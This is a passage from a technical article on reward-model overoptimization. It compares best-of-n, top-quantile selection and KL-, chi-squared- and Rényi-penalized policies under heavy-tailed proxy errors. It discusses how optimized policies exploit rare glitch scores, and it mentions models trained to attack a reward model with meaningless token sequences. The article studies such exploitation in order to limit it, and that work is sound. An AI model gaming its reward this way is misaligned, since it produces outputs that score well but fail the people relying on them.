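Putting n = e/q into the second line makes sₙ equal to e^(1/ν) · t. Dividing the second gain by the first, and using (1 + 1/ν) · Γ(1 + 1/ν) = Γ(2 + 1/ν), gives

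**best-of-n gain / top-quantile gain ≈ Γ(2 + 1/ν) · e^(−1/ν).**

The ratio of best-of-n's gain to top-quantile selection's gain is 0.85 at ν = 3 and 0.81 at ν = 2 (own derivation). For any error with a finite mean, it lies between 0.74 and 1. The approximation is already good at moderate budgets. For example, if V is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the error is Student-t with two degrees of freedom, then at 4.6 nats best-of-n gains 0.056 and top-quantile selection gains 0.069, a ratio of 0.81 (own calculation).

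In the same comparison, best-of-n has the higher mean proxy score, by a factor of Γ(2 − 1/ν) · e^(1/ν), which is 1.26 at ν = 3 and 1.46 at ν = 2 (own derivation). A developer who watched only the proxy would therefore prefer best-of-n, even though its true gain is smaller.

Since t grows like q^(−1/ν) and q = e^(−KL), both gains shrink like e^(−KL/ν). Each extra nat of KL reduces them to 72% of their previous value at ν = 3 and 61% at ν = 2. Best-of-n's gain is smaller by a constant factor, equivalent to less than half a nat of extra KL at ν = 2 or 3.

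### Small budgets in the glitch example

At small budgets the order reverses. The table gives true gains in the glitch example (own calculations).

| KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n | Top-quantile selection | KL-penalized optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.332 (n = 5) | 0.277 (q = 0.445) | 0.0037 |
| 2.81 | 0.457 (n = 44) | 0.462 (q = 0.060) | 0.0029 |
| 4.61 | 0.378 (n = 271) | 0.446 (q = 0.010) | 0.0017 |
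| 5.88 | 0.183 (n = 1,000) | 0.321 (q = 0.0028) | 0.0008 |

At 0.81 nats, best-of-n clearly does better than top-quantile selection. Glitches are still rare among the outputs it selects, and the calibration curve rises almost everywhere, so giving extra weight to high scores mostly favors good outputs. Top-quantile selection gives an output at the 56th percentile as much weight as one at the 99th. The two schemes perform equally well at about 2.6 nats, near n = 34. Beyond that, best-of-n's extra weight on the highest scores goes increasingly to glitches.

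The right-hand column would be very different with a perfect proxy. If U = V and V is uniform on [0,1], then at 0.81 nats the KL-penalized optimum gains 0.336, best-of-5 gains 0.333 and top-quantile selection gains 0.277 (own calculations). The KL-penalized optimum gains the most, as it must with a perfect proxy. A glitch in one of every thousand outputs makes its gain by far the smallest and barely changes the other two.

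According to several theorems, best-of-n and the KL-penalized optimum are nearly the same policy, which seems hard to reconcile with the table. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves such a result for answers of m symbols and exp(mδ) draws. As m grows, the best-of-n distribution approaches the optimum under a KL constraint, and the paper suggests this as a reason for best-of-n's strong results. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the connection to models with memory, in which later symbols depend on earlier ones.

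Mroueh has a version for finite n. If scores lie between −M and M, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the optimum at a limit of ln n nats is at most

√(2π) · (M/β) · (e^(2M/β) − 1) / √n,

where β is the penalty weight that produces that limit. When the scores span a range comparable to β, this is small for large n. In the glitch example the scores span 100. At 2.68 nats, where β = 14.5, the bound is over 2,000 nats (own calculation), which rules out nothing. The theorems are correct, but they describe problems in which no rare output scores far above the rest.

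### The same penalty with ranks as the reward

*BOND* (2024), which presents a method for training a model to imitate best-of-n, shows more exactly how best-of-n differs from KL-penalized reinforcement learning. Best-of-n weights each response in proportion to u^(n−1), where u is the quantile of its score. This weight equals exp((n − 1) · ln u), so best-of-n is a KL-penalized optimum with ln u in place of the score and β = 1/(n − 1). Drawing more samples is therefore equivalent to weakening the penalty.

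With this reward, an output at the top gets about 0 and one at the 90th percentile gets −0.105. A glitch can't get more than 0, whatever its raw score. *BOND* conjectures that such a reward is harder to exploit than the usual one, and the glitch example supports this. With the plain quantile u as the reward and β = 1/6, the KL-penalized optimum gains 0.33 at 0.81 nats, about ninety times its gain with raw scores (own calculation).

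The third scheme therefore fails because it combines the KL penalty with raw reward magnitudes, not because of the penalty alone. But using ranks instead doesn't remove the problem of heavy tails. With power-law errors, the optimum for a rank-based reward also loses its gain as β shrinks, for the same reason that best-of-n does as n grows.

### Independent errors cannot make selection harmful

Every gain so far has been zero or positive. When the error is independent of true value, this holds for any rule whose density ratio w(U) depends only on the score and never falls as the score rises. The proof takes two lines:

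1. Let g(v) be the mean of w(v + X). Since X has the same distribution at every v, and w never falls, g never falls either.
2. The true gain is the covariance of V and g(V), which equals ½ · E[(V − V′)(g(V) − g(V′))] for an independent copy V′, and the two brackets never have opposite signs.

The second step is Chebyshev's association inequality, which Gui and colleagues also use. The proof covers best-of-n, top-quantile selection, the KL-penalized optimum wherever one exists, and the low-KL policies that Kwa and colleagues constructed. It makes no assumption about the tail of X, so although heavy tails alone can erase the gain from selection, they can't push the result below a random draw.

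The argument holds as long as a more valuable output is at least as likely as a less valuable one to exceed any given score. This condition is slightly weaker than independence, and the glitch example satisfies it even though its errors are not strictly independent of V.

It does need a rule that looks only at the score. A trained model can tell outputs apart by their content, so it can favor bad outputs among those with equal scores. That is how a policy under a KL limit of 1 nat could lower the mean true value from the base policy's 0.5 to 0.14 in the previous section's example, where the errors were independent.

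### When bad outputs have the wider errors

Harm becomes possible once the spread of the error depends on the true value, as the earlier examples with Gaussian errors showed. Suppose an output of value v has a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ(v). The log-likelihood of a very high score s is then, apart from smaller terms,

−s²/(2σ(v)²) + s · v/σ(v)².

The first term grows like s² and depends only on the spread. The true value first appears in the second term, which grows like s. At high enough scores, the spread therefore always outweighs the true value, and Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) converges to the value at which the errors are widest. If that value is below μ, best-of-n eventually does worse than a random draw.

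They simulated this with V uniform and a standard deviation of 1. When the low-value outputs had the wider errors, V(n) peaked at n = 4, 6, 12 and 32 as the correlation between score and value rose from 0.5 to 0.8. By n = 512 it had fallen from its peak by between 0.60 and 1.94 standard deviations. No output is more than 1.73 standard deviations above μ, so the largest fall must have left V(n) below the mean value of a random draw. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, the fall would have come after n = 512. When the *high*-value outputs had the wider errors, V(n) kept rising at all six correlations.

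One of the failing proxies ranked outputs correctly 83% of the time. A check of average ranking accuracy would have passed it.

The outcome depends on which outputs are noisy, and knowing only that noise grows with |V| is not enough to predict it. If the noise is proportional to |V|, best-of-n converges to the worst outputs when they are further from zero than the best ones. When the best and worst are equally far from zero, the s² terms are equal and the smaller term favors the good outputs.

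### The turning point

Yano and colleagues turn this into an estimate of when more draws start to hurt. Right answers have Gaussian scores with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and wrong answers have mean μw and standard deviation σw. The dangerous case is μc > μw with σw > σc, where right answers do better on average but wrong ones vary more. The highest of n Gaussian scores is roughly the mean plus σ · √(2 ln n). The best wrong answer therefore catches up with the best right one when

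μc + σc · √(2 ln n) = μw + σw · √(2 ln n),

and solving for n gives

**n\* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).**

For the reward model RAMO on grade-school math problems, they measured means of −2.8 and −4.0 and variances of 0.49 and 1.4. The standard deviations are 0.70 and 1.18, so n\* = exp(1.44/0.467) ≈ 22 (own calculation).

The estimate is very sensitive to the measurements because the formula is exponential. A difference in means of 1.1 or 1.3 instead of 1.2 would give an n\* of 13 or 37, and halving the difference in spread would give about 230,000 (own calculations). The measurements also describe a whole set of problems, but the formula is meant for a single problem. Yano and colleagues call n\* a leading-order crossover rather than the exact optimum. Among other things, the formula ignores how common right answers are.

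### Unequal spread under all three schemes

To compare the three schemes, let V be 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that μ = 0.5. Errors are Gaussian with mean zero, and their standard deviation is 1 for good outputs (V = 1) and 1.5 for bad ones (V = 0). An output that scores 2 is good with probability 0.69, one that scores 4 with probability 0.37, and one that scores 6 with probability 0.016.

For the KL-penalized optimum the calculation is short. The mean of exp(X/β) for a Gaussian error is exp(σ²/(2β²)), so the odds of a good output are multiplied by

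exp( 1/β − (1.5² − 1²)/(2β²) ).

This is largest at β = 1.25 and returns to 1 at β = 0.625. Below that, bad outputs gain weight. For top-quantile selection, the gain is zero when the cutoff is a score of 3, which is two standard deviations above the mean for both good and bad outputs. The table gives the results for all three schemes (own calculations).

| Scheme | Highest true gain | KL at the highest gain | KL at which the gain is gone | Gain in the limit |
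|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.147 (n = 5) | 0.81 | 3.2 (n ≈ 64) | −0.5 |
| Top-quantile selection | 0.165 (q ≈ 0.33) | 1.1 | 3.8 (q = 0.023) | −0.5 |
| KL-penalized optimum | 0.099 (β = 1.25) | 0.50 | 2.1 (β = 0.625) | −0.5 |

All three schemes eventually produce only bad outputs. The KL-penalized optimum gains the least and becomes harmful first, while top-quantile selection becomes harmful last. This order is the same as in the glitch example at large budgets, even though the scores here have no heavy tail.

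Yano and colleagues derived their formula from the crossover, the n at which bad outputs become as common as good ones among the winners. For this case it gives n\* = e² ≈ 7.4, far below the actual crossover at n = 64, because the approximation √(2 ln n) is much too large at small n. The estimate is more useful here as a guide to the true peak, which is at n = 5.

Heavier tails would make this particular problem milder. Suppose good and bad outputs both had power-law errors with ν = 2, and the errors of the bad outputs were twice as wide. Bad outputs would then clear any distant cutoff 2² = 4 times as often as good ones. One selected output in five would be good, and the gain would level off at −0.3 for best-of-n and top-quantile selection (own calculation). With Gaussian errors, the advantage of the wider distribution keeps growing as the cutoff rises, so the gain falls to −0.5. The gain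 of the low-KL policies would still return to zero.

The tails can also differ in shape. Gui and colleagues show that if wrong answers have the heavier tail, best-of-n converges to wrong answers even when right ones usually score higher. An extreme score is evidence for the kind of output with the heaviest tail. If the tails are equally heavy, it is evidence for the kind with the widest errors, and if those are also equal, for the kind with the highest value.

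### Is KL divergence a fair currency?

Comparing methods at equal KL divergence is standard practice. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), for instance, uses the usual formula to calculate the divergence for best-of-n and measures it for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the same comparison in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the model and to overoptimize it. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. They concluded that KL is an inadequate measure of how much optimization has occurred. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) takes their results as evidence that best-of-n often gives a better trade-off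 between win rate and KL than reinforcement learning.

The KL-penalized optimum has the lowest KL of any policy with the same mean proxy score, so a trained model that needs more KL than best-of-n for the same score has not reached the optimum. One likely reason for the extra KL is that KL counts every change, including those that don't affect the score. If a model learns to open each answer with a greeting that it previously used in one answer in a thousand, its KL rises by up to ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats even if greetings don't affect the reward (own calculation). Best-of-n and top-quantile selection avoid this extra KL because their density ratios depend only on the score.

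KL can also barely change while selection gets much stronger. In one example from Beirami and colleagues, the best of five possible outputs has probability 0.0001, and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100, the true KL is 1.41 nats, barely above the ln 4 ≈ 1.39 of a policy that always returns the second-best output, yet the best output is about 100 times as likely as under the base policy. The usual formula gives 3.62 nats (own calculations).

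A more serious objection is that rare outputs with enormous density ratios hardly affect KL. The Rényi divergences, for which Mroueh derives the best-of-n values, show this. The Rényi divergence of order α equals KL at α = 1, gives more weight to large density ratios as α rises, and becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio as α goes to infinity. Over that range, it rises only from 5.91 to 6.91 nats for best-of-1000, and it stays at ln(1/q) for top-quantile selection. For the low-KL policy that favors scores above 10,000, it rises from 0.02 nats at α = 1 to 13.8 at α = 2 and 20.7 in the limit (own calculations). KL is thus a reasonable summary for the two rank-based schemes but a very poor one for policies like this.

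The schemes can also be matched by largest density ratio or by number of samples per answer, instead of by KL divergence. Both measures equal n for best-of-n. For top-quantile selection, both equal 1/q if the cutoff is known and the number of samples is averaged over many answers. Under either measure, the fair match is therefore n = 1/q instead of n = e/q, which changes the ranking. The table shows the best-of-n gain divided by the top-quantile gain at large budgets, for power-law errors independent of a bounded V (own derivations).

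| What the two schemes have in common | ν = 2 | ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Largest density ratio, or draws per answer | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Mean proxy score | 1.18 | 1.07 |

Top-quantile selection does better at equal KL, and best-of-n does better by the other three measures. Which scheme is better under heavy tails therefore depends on the measure, and the advantage is modest either way. The ranking can also change at small budgets. In the glitch example, drawing from the top tenth gains 0.446 and best-of-10 gains 0.405, although both have a largest ratio of 10.

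No such change of currency rescues the KL-penalized optimum in the glitch example, because its gain there is tiny at every β.

For a developer worried about rare disasters, the largest density ratio seems the right measure, because the bound on a quantilizer's expected harm depends on it. The number of draws is better for judging the compute used per answer, and it can be large even when KL is small. For example, the policy that makes a trillion draws about once in 900 answers has a KL of only 0.02 nats but averages about a billion draws per answer (own calculation). For a trained model, though, the number of draws per answer understates how far training has moved it. The selection took place during training, so the model needs only one draw per answer.

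## Penalizing large density ratios instead of KL

In the earlier power-law example, a policy made some outputs a billion times as likely with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats, because KL counts only the logarithm of each density ratio. The chi-squared and Rényi divergences grow much faster when a ratio is large. If the tails are not too heavy, capping either one prevents a policy from reaching arbitrarily high scores with a divergence near zero. But the true gain can still vanish as the cap increases, as it does for best-of-n when n grows.

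### Two divergences that grow faster than KL

Where KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio under the new policy, the *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself:

χ² = (mean density ratio under the new policy) − 1.

The *Rényi divergence* of order α, for α above 1, averages a power of the ratio and then takes a logarithm:

D_α = ln( mean of ratio^(α−1) under the new policy ) / (α − 1).

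The Rényi divergence of order α equals KL at α = 1 and ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2. For a given policy, it never falls as α rises from 1.

The two examples that introduced KL show the difference. For the one-in-a-million output, χ² is 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 0.99 − 1 ≈ 100 (own calculation).

| | From 1 in 100 to 10% | From 1 in a million to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 10 | 10,000 |
| KL divergence | 0.14 | 0.08 |
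| Chi-squared divergence | 0.82 | 100 |
| Rényi divergence, α = 2 | 0.60 | 4.6 |
| Rényi divergence, α = 10 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

The change to the very rare output is the smaller of the two when measured by KL, but over 100 times larger than the other change when measured by chi-squared. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain this by writing both penalties in terms of the log density ratio. For large ratios, the KL penalty grows linearly in the log ratio and the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially.

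The same thing happens to the policies that Kwa and colleagues constructed. If the reference policy scores above t with probability t^(−3), such a policy raises that probability to 10/t. As t grows, its KL divergence goes to zero, but its chi-squared divergence, about (10/t)² / t^(−3) = 100t, goes to infinity (own calculation).

### The optimum under a Rényi cap

Zhang and colleagues derive the policy with the highest mean score when the Rényi divergence may not exceed a budget ε. Write w for an output's density ratio. Under the base policy, w must average 1, and w^α must average at most e^((α−1)ε). Introducing a multiplier for each constraint, t and λ, turns the problem into a separate one for each output, which is to choose w ≥ 0 to maximize

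(U − t) · w − λ · w^α.

If the score U is at or below t, the best choice is w = 0. Otherwise the derivative is zero when U − t = αλ · w^(α−1), so

**w is proportional to (U − t)^(1/(α−1)) above the threshold t, and zero below it.**

If m is the total base probability of the outputs tied for the top score, the budget determines t unless it is at least ln(1/m). In that case, the optimal policy chooses only among those outputs.

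If two outputs score 1 and 100 points above the threshold, the KL-penalized optimum with β = 1 makes the density ratio of the higher-scoring one e^99 times as large. Penalizing large density ratios instead reduces this factor to 100 at α = 2, 10 at α = 3 and about 1.7 at α = 10 (own calculations). As α grows, the exponent 1/(α − 1) goes to zero and the weights of all outputs above the threshold become equal, which is top-quantile selection. As α falls to 1, the weights approach the exponential form of the KL-penalized optimum.

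Extreme scores have less influence because a power has replaced the exponential. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the truncation, but that seems wrong, because the truncation removes the low scores.

In the glitch example, the order makes an enormous difference. The table gives the highest true gain at any budget (own calculations).

| Order α | Highest true gain | Share of glitches at that point |
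|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.0037 | 18% |
| 2 (chi-squared) | 0.193 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.360 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.453 | 5% |
| No upper limit (top-quantile selection) | 0.469 | 3% |

The chi-squared penalty does about fifty times better than the KL penalty, but less than half as well as top-quantile selection because it still depends on the magnitudes of the scores. If the glitches scored 1,000 instead of 100, its highest gain would fall from 0.193 to 0.058. At order 10, the highest gain would fall only from 0.453 to 0.447.

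With power-law errors of tail index ν, independent of a bounded V, the gain at a high threshold follows from a result used for best-of-n. At a high score s, the mean true value exceeds μ by about (ν + 1) · Var(V)/s. Averaging 1/s over the optimal policy gives

**true gain ≈ (ν − 1/(α − 1)) · Var(V)/t** (own derivation).

For very large α this is the top-quantile formula. The threshold grows like e^(ε/ν), so each extra nat of Rényi budget multiplies the gain by e^(−1/ν), just as an extra nat of KL does under best-of-n and top-quantile selection. A Rényi cap thus makes the optimum well defined, but the gain at that optimum still declines, at the same slow rate as under the other two schemes.

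### How heavy the tail may be

The derivation assumes that |U|^(α/(α−1)) has a finite mean under the base policy. A power law meets this condition only if

**ν > α/(α − 1).**

The tail index must therefore exceed 2 for chi-squared, 1.5 for α = 3 and 1.11 for α = 10. Any power law with a finite mean meets this condition if α is high enough.

If the condition fails, the cap does not prevent catastrophic Goodhart. Suppose the score has tail index 1.5 and the cap is on chi-squared instead of KL. A policy can raise the probability of scoring above t from t^(−1.5) to t^(−0.9). As t grows, its chi-squared divergence, about t^(−0.3), goes to zero, but the outputs above t alone contribute at least t^(0.1) to the mean score, which goes to infinity (own calculation).

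For milder tails, no heavier than exp(−x^θ) up to scale, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for any policy, optimal or not:

rise in mean proxy score ≤ C · (2^(1/θ) · (D_α + K)^(1/θ) + 2).

Here C is the scale of the scores and K depends on α and θ. Under this bound, the proxy score cannot rise without limit at a fixed budget, and it grows at most like the budget to the power 1/θ. The bound is very loose at small budgets. With θ = 1/2 and α = 2, K is about 9.1, so the bound permits a rise of about 335 · C even when the divergence is zero (own calculation).

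Zhang and colleagues say this prevents catastrophic Goodhart "in the reward model". That qualification matters because the theorem bounds only the proxy score, so it does not guarantee any gain in true value. A policy could meet the cap and raise its proxy score modestly, yet have lower true value than the base policy. In the earlier example where bad outputs had wider Gaussian errors, the optimal policy under a Rényi constraint of any order ends up producing only bad outputs as the budget grows (own derivation).

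Most training methods would subtract the Rényi divergence from the score instead of capping it, and this can leave the objective without a maximum. Restricting the policy to the top fraction q of outputs makes the penalty β · ln(1/q) at every order α. If P(U > t) = exp(−√t), those outputs all score above (ln(1/q))², which exceeds any multiple of ln(1/q) once q is small enough. The penalized objective is therefore unbounded for every α and β (own derivation). Subtracting χ² itself instead of its logarithm avoids this if the score has finite variance, because the mean score can then rise at most in proportion to √χ².

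### A lower bound on true gain

Unlike the Rényi bound on the proxy score, chi-squared also yields a bound on true value. Moving from the base policy to the new one changes the mean error by the covariance of X and w under the base policy. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of w is exactly √χ². Since U = V + X,

**true gain ≥ rise in mean proxy score − (standard deviation of X) · √χ².**

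This bound holds for any relation between error and true value, and for heavy-tailed errors if their variance is finite. Replacing χ² with KL gives no such bound, because the low-KL policies can raise the mean error by any amount.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a sharper version. They define a proxy as a score that has a positive correlation r with true value under the base policy. If σ_V and σ_U are the standard deviations of V and U there, then

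true gain/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · ( rise in proxy/σ_U − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

The glitch example barely meets their definition. The glitches account for nearly all the variance of the score, so r is 0.09. If a policy weights each output in proportion to its score, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.070, and the actual gain is 0.139 (own calculations). For a score with infinite variance, r is undefined and the theorem doesn't apply.

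They also show that, for any r between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but no policy makes the guarantee's lower bound positive. For r up to 1/2, their example has two starting situations that the policy cannot choose between, and much of the proxy's variation comes from the difference between them. For a single prompt, where a policy can reweight outputs freely, a small enough shift towards higher scores always makes the bound positive (own derivation). This limitation therefore matters more for training over many prompts, where some of the correlation may only reflect which prompts are easy.

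*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) also arrives at a chi-squared penalty, but uses it to address errors that come from having too little data. Its method, χPO, modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model and has a KL penalty built in. χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing ln(ratio) with ratio + ln(ratio), which amounts to penalizing chi-squared and KL together.

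If rewards range from 0 to R, the largest density ratio at the optimum is then of order 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the first is about 21 and the second is about 490 million (own calculation).

In one of their examples, the base policy gives a safe answer worth 0.5 half the time. Two rare answers, each with probability 1/(2N), where N is the number of labeled pairs, are worth 1 and 0, and all other answers are worth 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, so the fitted reward may swap their values. If it does, for N = 1,000 and β ≈ 0.03, the optimal KL-penalized policy returns the worthless rare answer 99.99% of the time (own calculation). The χPO policy returns it at most about 3% of the time and mostly gives the safe answer.

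Their main theorem shows that the trained policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most order √(C/N), where C is 1 plus the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence from the base policy. With enough data, the trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy the data cover well. Standard DPO has no such guarantee, because the amount of data it needs depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

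The theorem assumes bounded rewards and Bradley–Terry preferences, and its bound contains a factor of e^(2R). For a reward range of 100, that factor makes the bound useless, so the result supports chi-squared as a remedy for scarce data but not specifically for heavy tails. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), a theoretical paper on the family of penalties that includes KL and chi-squared, also describes the mixed penalty as a stronger regularizer than KL.

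### Training with the stronger penalties

Zhang and colleagues compared every whole-number order from 1 to 10 in a larger experiment that included the collapse under a KL penalty described earlier. They trained the same model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for up to 1,500 steps, both on the original proxy scores (κ = 1) and on scores raised to a power κ of 6, 8 or 10. If the original scores have Gaussian-like tails, raising them to the power κ gives θ = 2/κ, so a power of 8 produces tails like exp(−x^(1/4)). Every ten steps, they used the stronger reward model to score the answers to 128 held-out prompts.

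The judged reward collapsed under the KL penalty when κ was above 1, but under penalties of every order from 2 to 10 it typically rose and then leveled off. As the proxy score increased, the judged reward began to fall under KL but kept rising under the higher-order penalties over the range those runs covered. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained a model to attack a reward model with meaningless token sequences.

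The main weakness is that every run used β = 1. The same β is a stronger penalty at a higher order, so the higher-order runs may have leveled off because they moved less from the reference policy. Comparing runs at equal proxy scores helps somewhat, but a run that stops at a lower score may never reach the point where the judged reward starts to decline. A fairer test would tune β separately for each order and compare the best judged rewards.

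The heavy tails were also artificial. Because the transformation keeps the ranking of outputs, it can't reproduce a rare failure that moves a mediocre answer to the top of the ranking. The models were small, and the judge was itself a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters, so a fall in its score is only indirect evidence of a fall in true value. The divergence estimates came from 16 prompts. If a policy exploits the reward once in a thousand answers, 16 answers will contain no exploit 98% of the time (own calculation), and the estimate will miss the outputs that dominate the Rényi divergence.

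As a check on the transformation, Zhang and colleagues instead added heavy-tailed random noise to the scores. The judged reward again leveled off, but these runs used only orders from 2 to 10, so they include no comparison with KL. The noise averaged zero for every output. If it was drawn afresh each time, no output was overrated on average, so the runs tested tolerance of noisy training rather than resistance to exploitation.

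Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarization, using a model with about a billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. With β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, a standard setting for DPO, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, the win rates were 48.0% for χPO and 38.0% for DPO. With β = 0.005 and four passes, χPO still won 51.6% and DPO only 0.5%. The same β again meant a stronger penalty for χPO, whose policies stayed much closer to the base policy in KL. At its best setting, χPO was hardly better than DPO, but its win rate fell far less after four passes at either β.

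Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the penalty strength separately for each divergence, which makes their comparison the fairest of the three. Their language-model test used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The median reward over five runs was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The 0.13 advantage of chi-squared over KL is smaller than the spread between the KL runs.

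The other four tests were simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid world. When the penalty applied to the choice of action at each step, chi-squared beat KL only in traffic control. When it applied to the states and actions that the policy actually reached, chi-squared beat KL in all four, and both divergences generally did better than they had with the stepwise penalty. A small change in each action can lead to very different states later, so where developers measure the divergence may matter more than which divergence they use. For a chatbot giving a single answer, the two ways of measuring are equivalent.

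### Capping the ratio during training

GRPO already limits a density ratio by clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability too much in one update. But this ratio compares each token's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy before the update, not under the base policy (*A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO*, 2026). If each update can make a rare token 20% more likely, a hundred updates can make it about 80 million times as likely (own calculation). Clipping keeps training stable, but it therefore does not bound harm as a quantilizer does.

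Capping the ratio between the trained policy's and the base policy's probabilities for each whole answer would provide that bound. The ratio is easy to compute for any sampled answer because both models assign the answer a probability. A developer could withhold the reward from answers whose ratio exceeds the cap, but this affects only answers sampled during training.

The larger difficulty is that small changes of style compound over a long answer, even when they have nothing to do with the score. If each token's distribution has a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 from the base model's, independently of the others, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a chi-squared divergence of 1.01^1000 − 1 ≈ 21,000 (own calculation). A cap on the whole answer's divergence tight enough to exclude rare exploits would also exclude most ordinary training, unless the developer could keep the style of the answers almost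 fixed.

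## Versions of best-of-n that hold back from the top score

The penalties in the previous section act during training. A developer can also hold back at selection time, by drawing n candidates but not always returning the highest-scoring one. In plain best-of-n, n controls both how widely the method searches and how strongly it favors high scores. Most of the methods below control the two separately. When errors are heavy-tailed, it matters a lot whether a method uses the ranks of the scores or their magnitudes.

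### Soft best-of-n with a glitch among the candidates

*Soft best-of-n* picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(U/β). This is nearly the same as plain best-of-n when β is small, and nearly the same as choosing a candidate uniformly at random when β is large. As n grows, the output distribution approaches the KL-penalized optimum with the same β, but no output becomes more than n times as likely as under the base policy.

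The rule depends on the magnitudes of the scores. Suppose one of 100 candidates is a glitch that scores 100, and the other 99 are ordinary outputs with correct scores between 0 and 1. The table shows what happens as β shrinks (own calculations).

| β | Chance of picking the glitch | Mean true value, no glitch present | Mean true value, one glitch present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7% | 0.501 | 0.501 |
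| 30 | 22% | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| 20 | 59% | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 0.508 | 0.500 |
| 1 | almost 100% | 0.58 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 0.90 | 0.500 |

The 99 ordinary outputs together outweigh the glitch only if β is above about 22. At β = 22, an output scoring 1 has just 5% more weight than one scoring 0, so the rule chooses almost at random among ordinary outputs. Softening the choice therefore gives no useful protection against a single enormous score. It also reduces the gain when there is no glitch. At n = 45 and β = 0.1, soft best-of-n gains about 0.38 in the glitch example, compared with 0.457 for plain best-of-n (own calculation).

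If each of the 100 candidates is scored by its percentile instead of its raw score and β stays at 0.1, the glitch is only one place ahead of the runner-up, so the rule picks it 9.5% of the time and the mean true value is 0.86. The strength of selection also no longer depends on n. With the best β, this version gains 0.457 even with 10,000 candidates, where plain best-of-n gains almost nothing (own calculations).

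Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on their set of 60,000 responses to one prompt. When the proxy ranked the top 5% of responses in the wrong order, soft best-of-n with the best β gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n with the same number of candidates, from about n = 50 onward. This doesn't conflict with the table, because the proxy's error in this test was the wrong order rather than a handful of scores a hundred times higher than the rest.

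### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

*Best-of-Poisson* makes the number of candidates random. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean m, adds one so that there is always at least one candidate, and runs plain best-of-n with that many. Averaging the best-of-n weight over the Poisson distribution gives

**w(u) = (mu + 1) · exp(m(u − 1)).**

This rises to m + 1 at the top and depends only on ranks, so the size of a glitch score has no effect. In the glitch example, its highest gain is 0.457, the same as with plain best-of-n (own calculation).

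Its main attraction is that it approximates the KL-penalized optimum for a reward that is uniform between 0 and 1, such as the percentile. Khalaf and colleagues find that its KL divergence exceeds the optimum's by at most 0.007 nats at the same mean reward. Plain best-of-n is already within about 0.02 nats of that optimum (own calculation), so the improvement is slight. The more practical advantage is that m can take any value, which allows settings between n = 1 and n = 2.

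All these methods still need someone to choose a strength. *HedgeTune*, from the same paper, does this with a sample of outputs for which the developer has both proxy scores and true rewards, the latter perhaps from a stronger but more expensive judge. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and then looks for the strength at which the mean true reward stops rising. For soft best-of-n with many candidates, this is where

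covariance of true reward and percentile, among selected outputs = 0.

Stronger selection helps while the covariance is positive, because the higher-ranked of the selected outputs are still better on average, and hurts once the covariance is negative.

A single solution is the best setting only if the mean true reward has a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues derive this from two conditions on the selection rule. First, a stronger setting must shift probability toward higher scores, so that the ratio of the new density to the old one rises with the score. Second, the rate at which the log density changes with the setting's strength must also rise with the score. As the setting gets stronger, the true reward can then keep improving, keep declining, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the last pattern "reward grokking".

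The calibration curve must also turn at most once, as noted under best-of-n. In the earlier example where V(n) turns twice, HedgeTune's equation has solutions at a peak near n = 4 and at the bottom of a trough near n = 122 (own calculation).

HedgeTune's reliance on a labeled sample is a bigger limitation when reward errors are heavy-tailed. In the glitch example, a sample of 1,000 outputs contains no glitch 37% of the time, and HedgeTune then has no evidence for holding back (own calculation).

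Khalaf and colleagues also tested the methods on trained reward models. A large reward model stood in for true reward and labeled between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs of answers, in some runs with 25% label noise. Small reward models with 44 million parameters were trained on these labels and then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In cases where true reward eventually fell under plain best-of-n, soft best-of-n with a tuned β reached the peak and stayed there. Tuning n in plain best-of-n or m in Best-of-Poisson also avoided the decline, so the benefit came largely from tuning rather than from any one rule. For some reward models whose scores conflicted with true reward throughout, the best choice was no selection at all.

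### A guarantee that does not worsen with n

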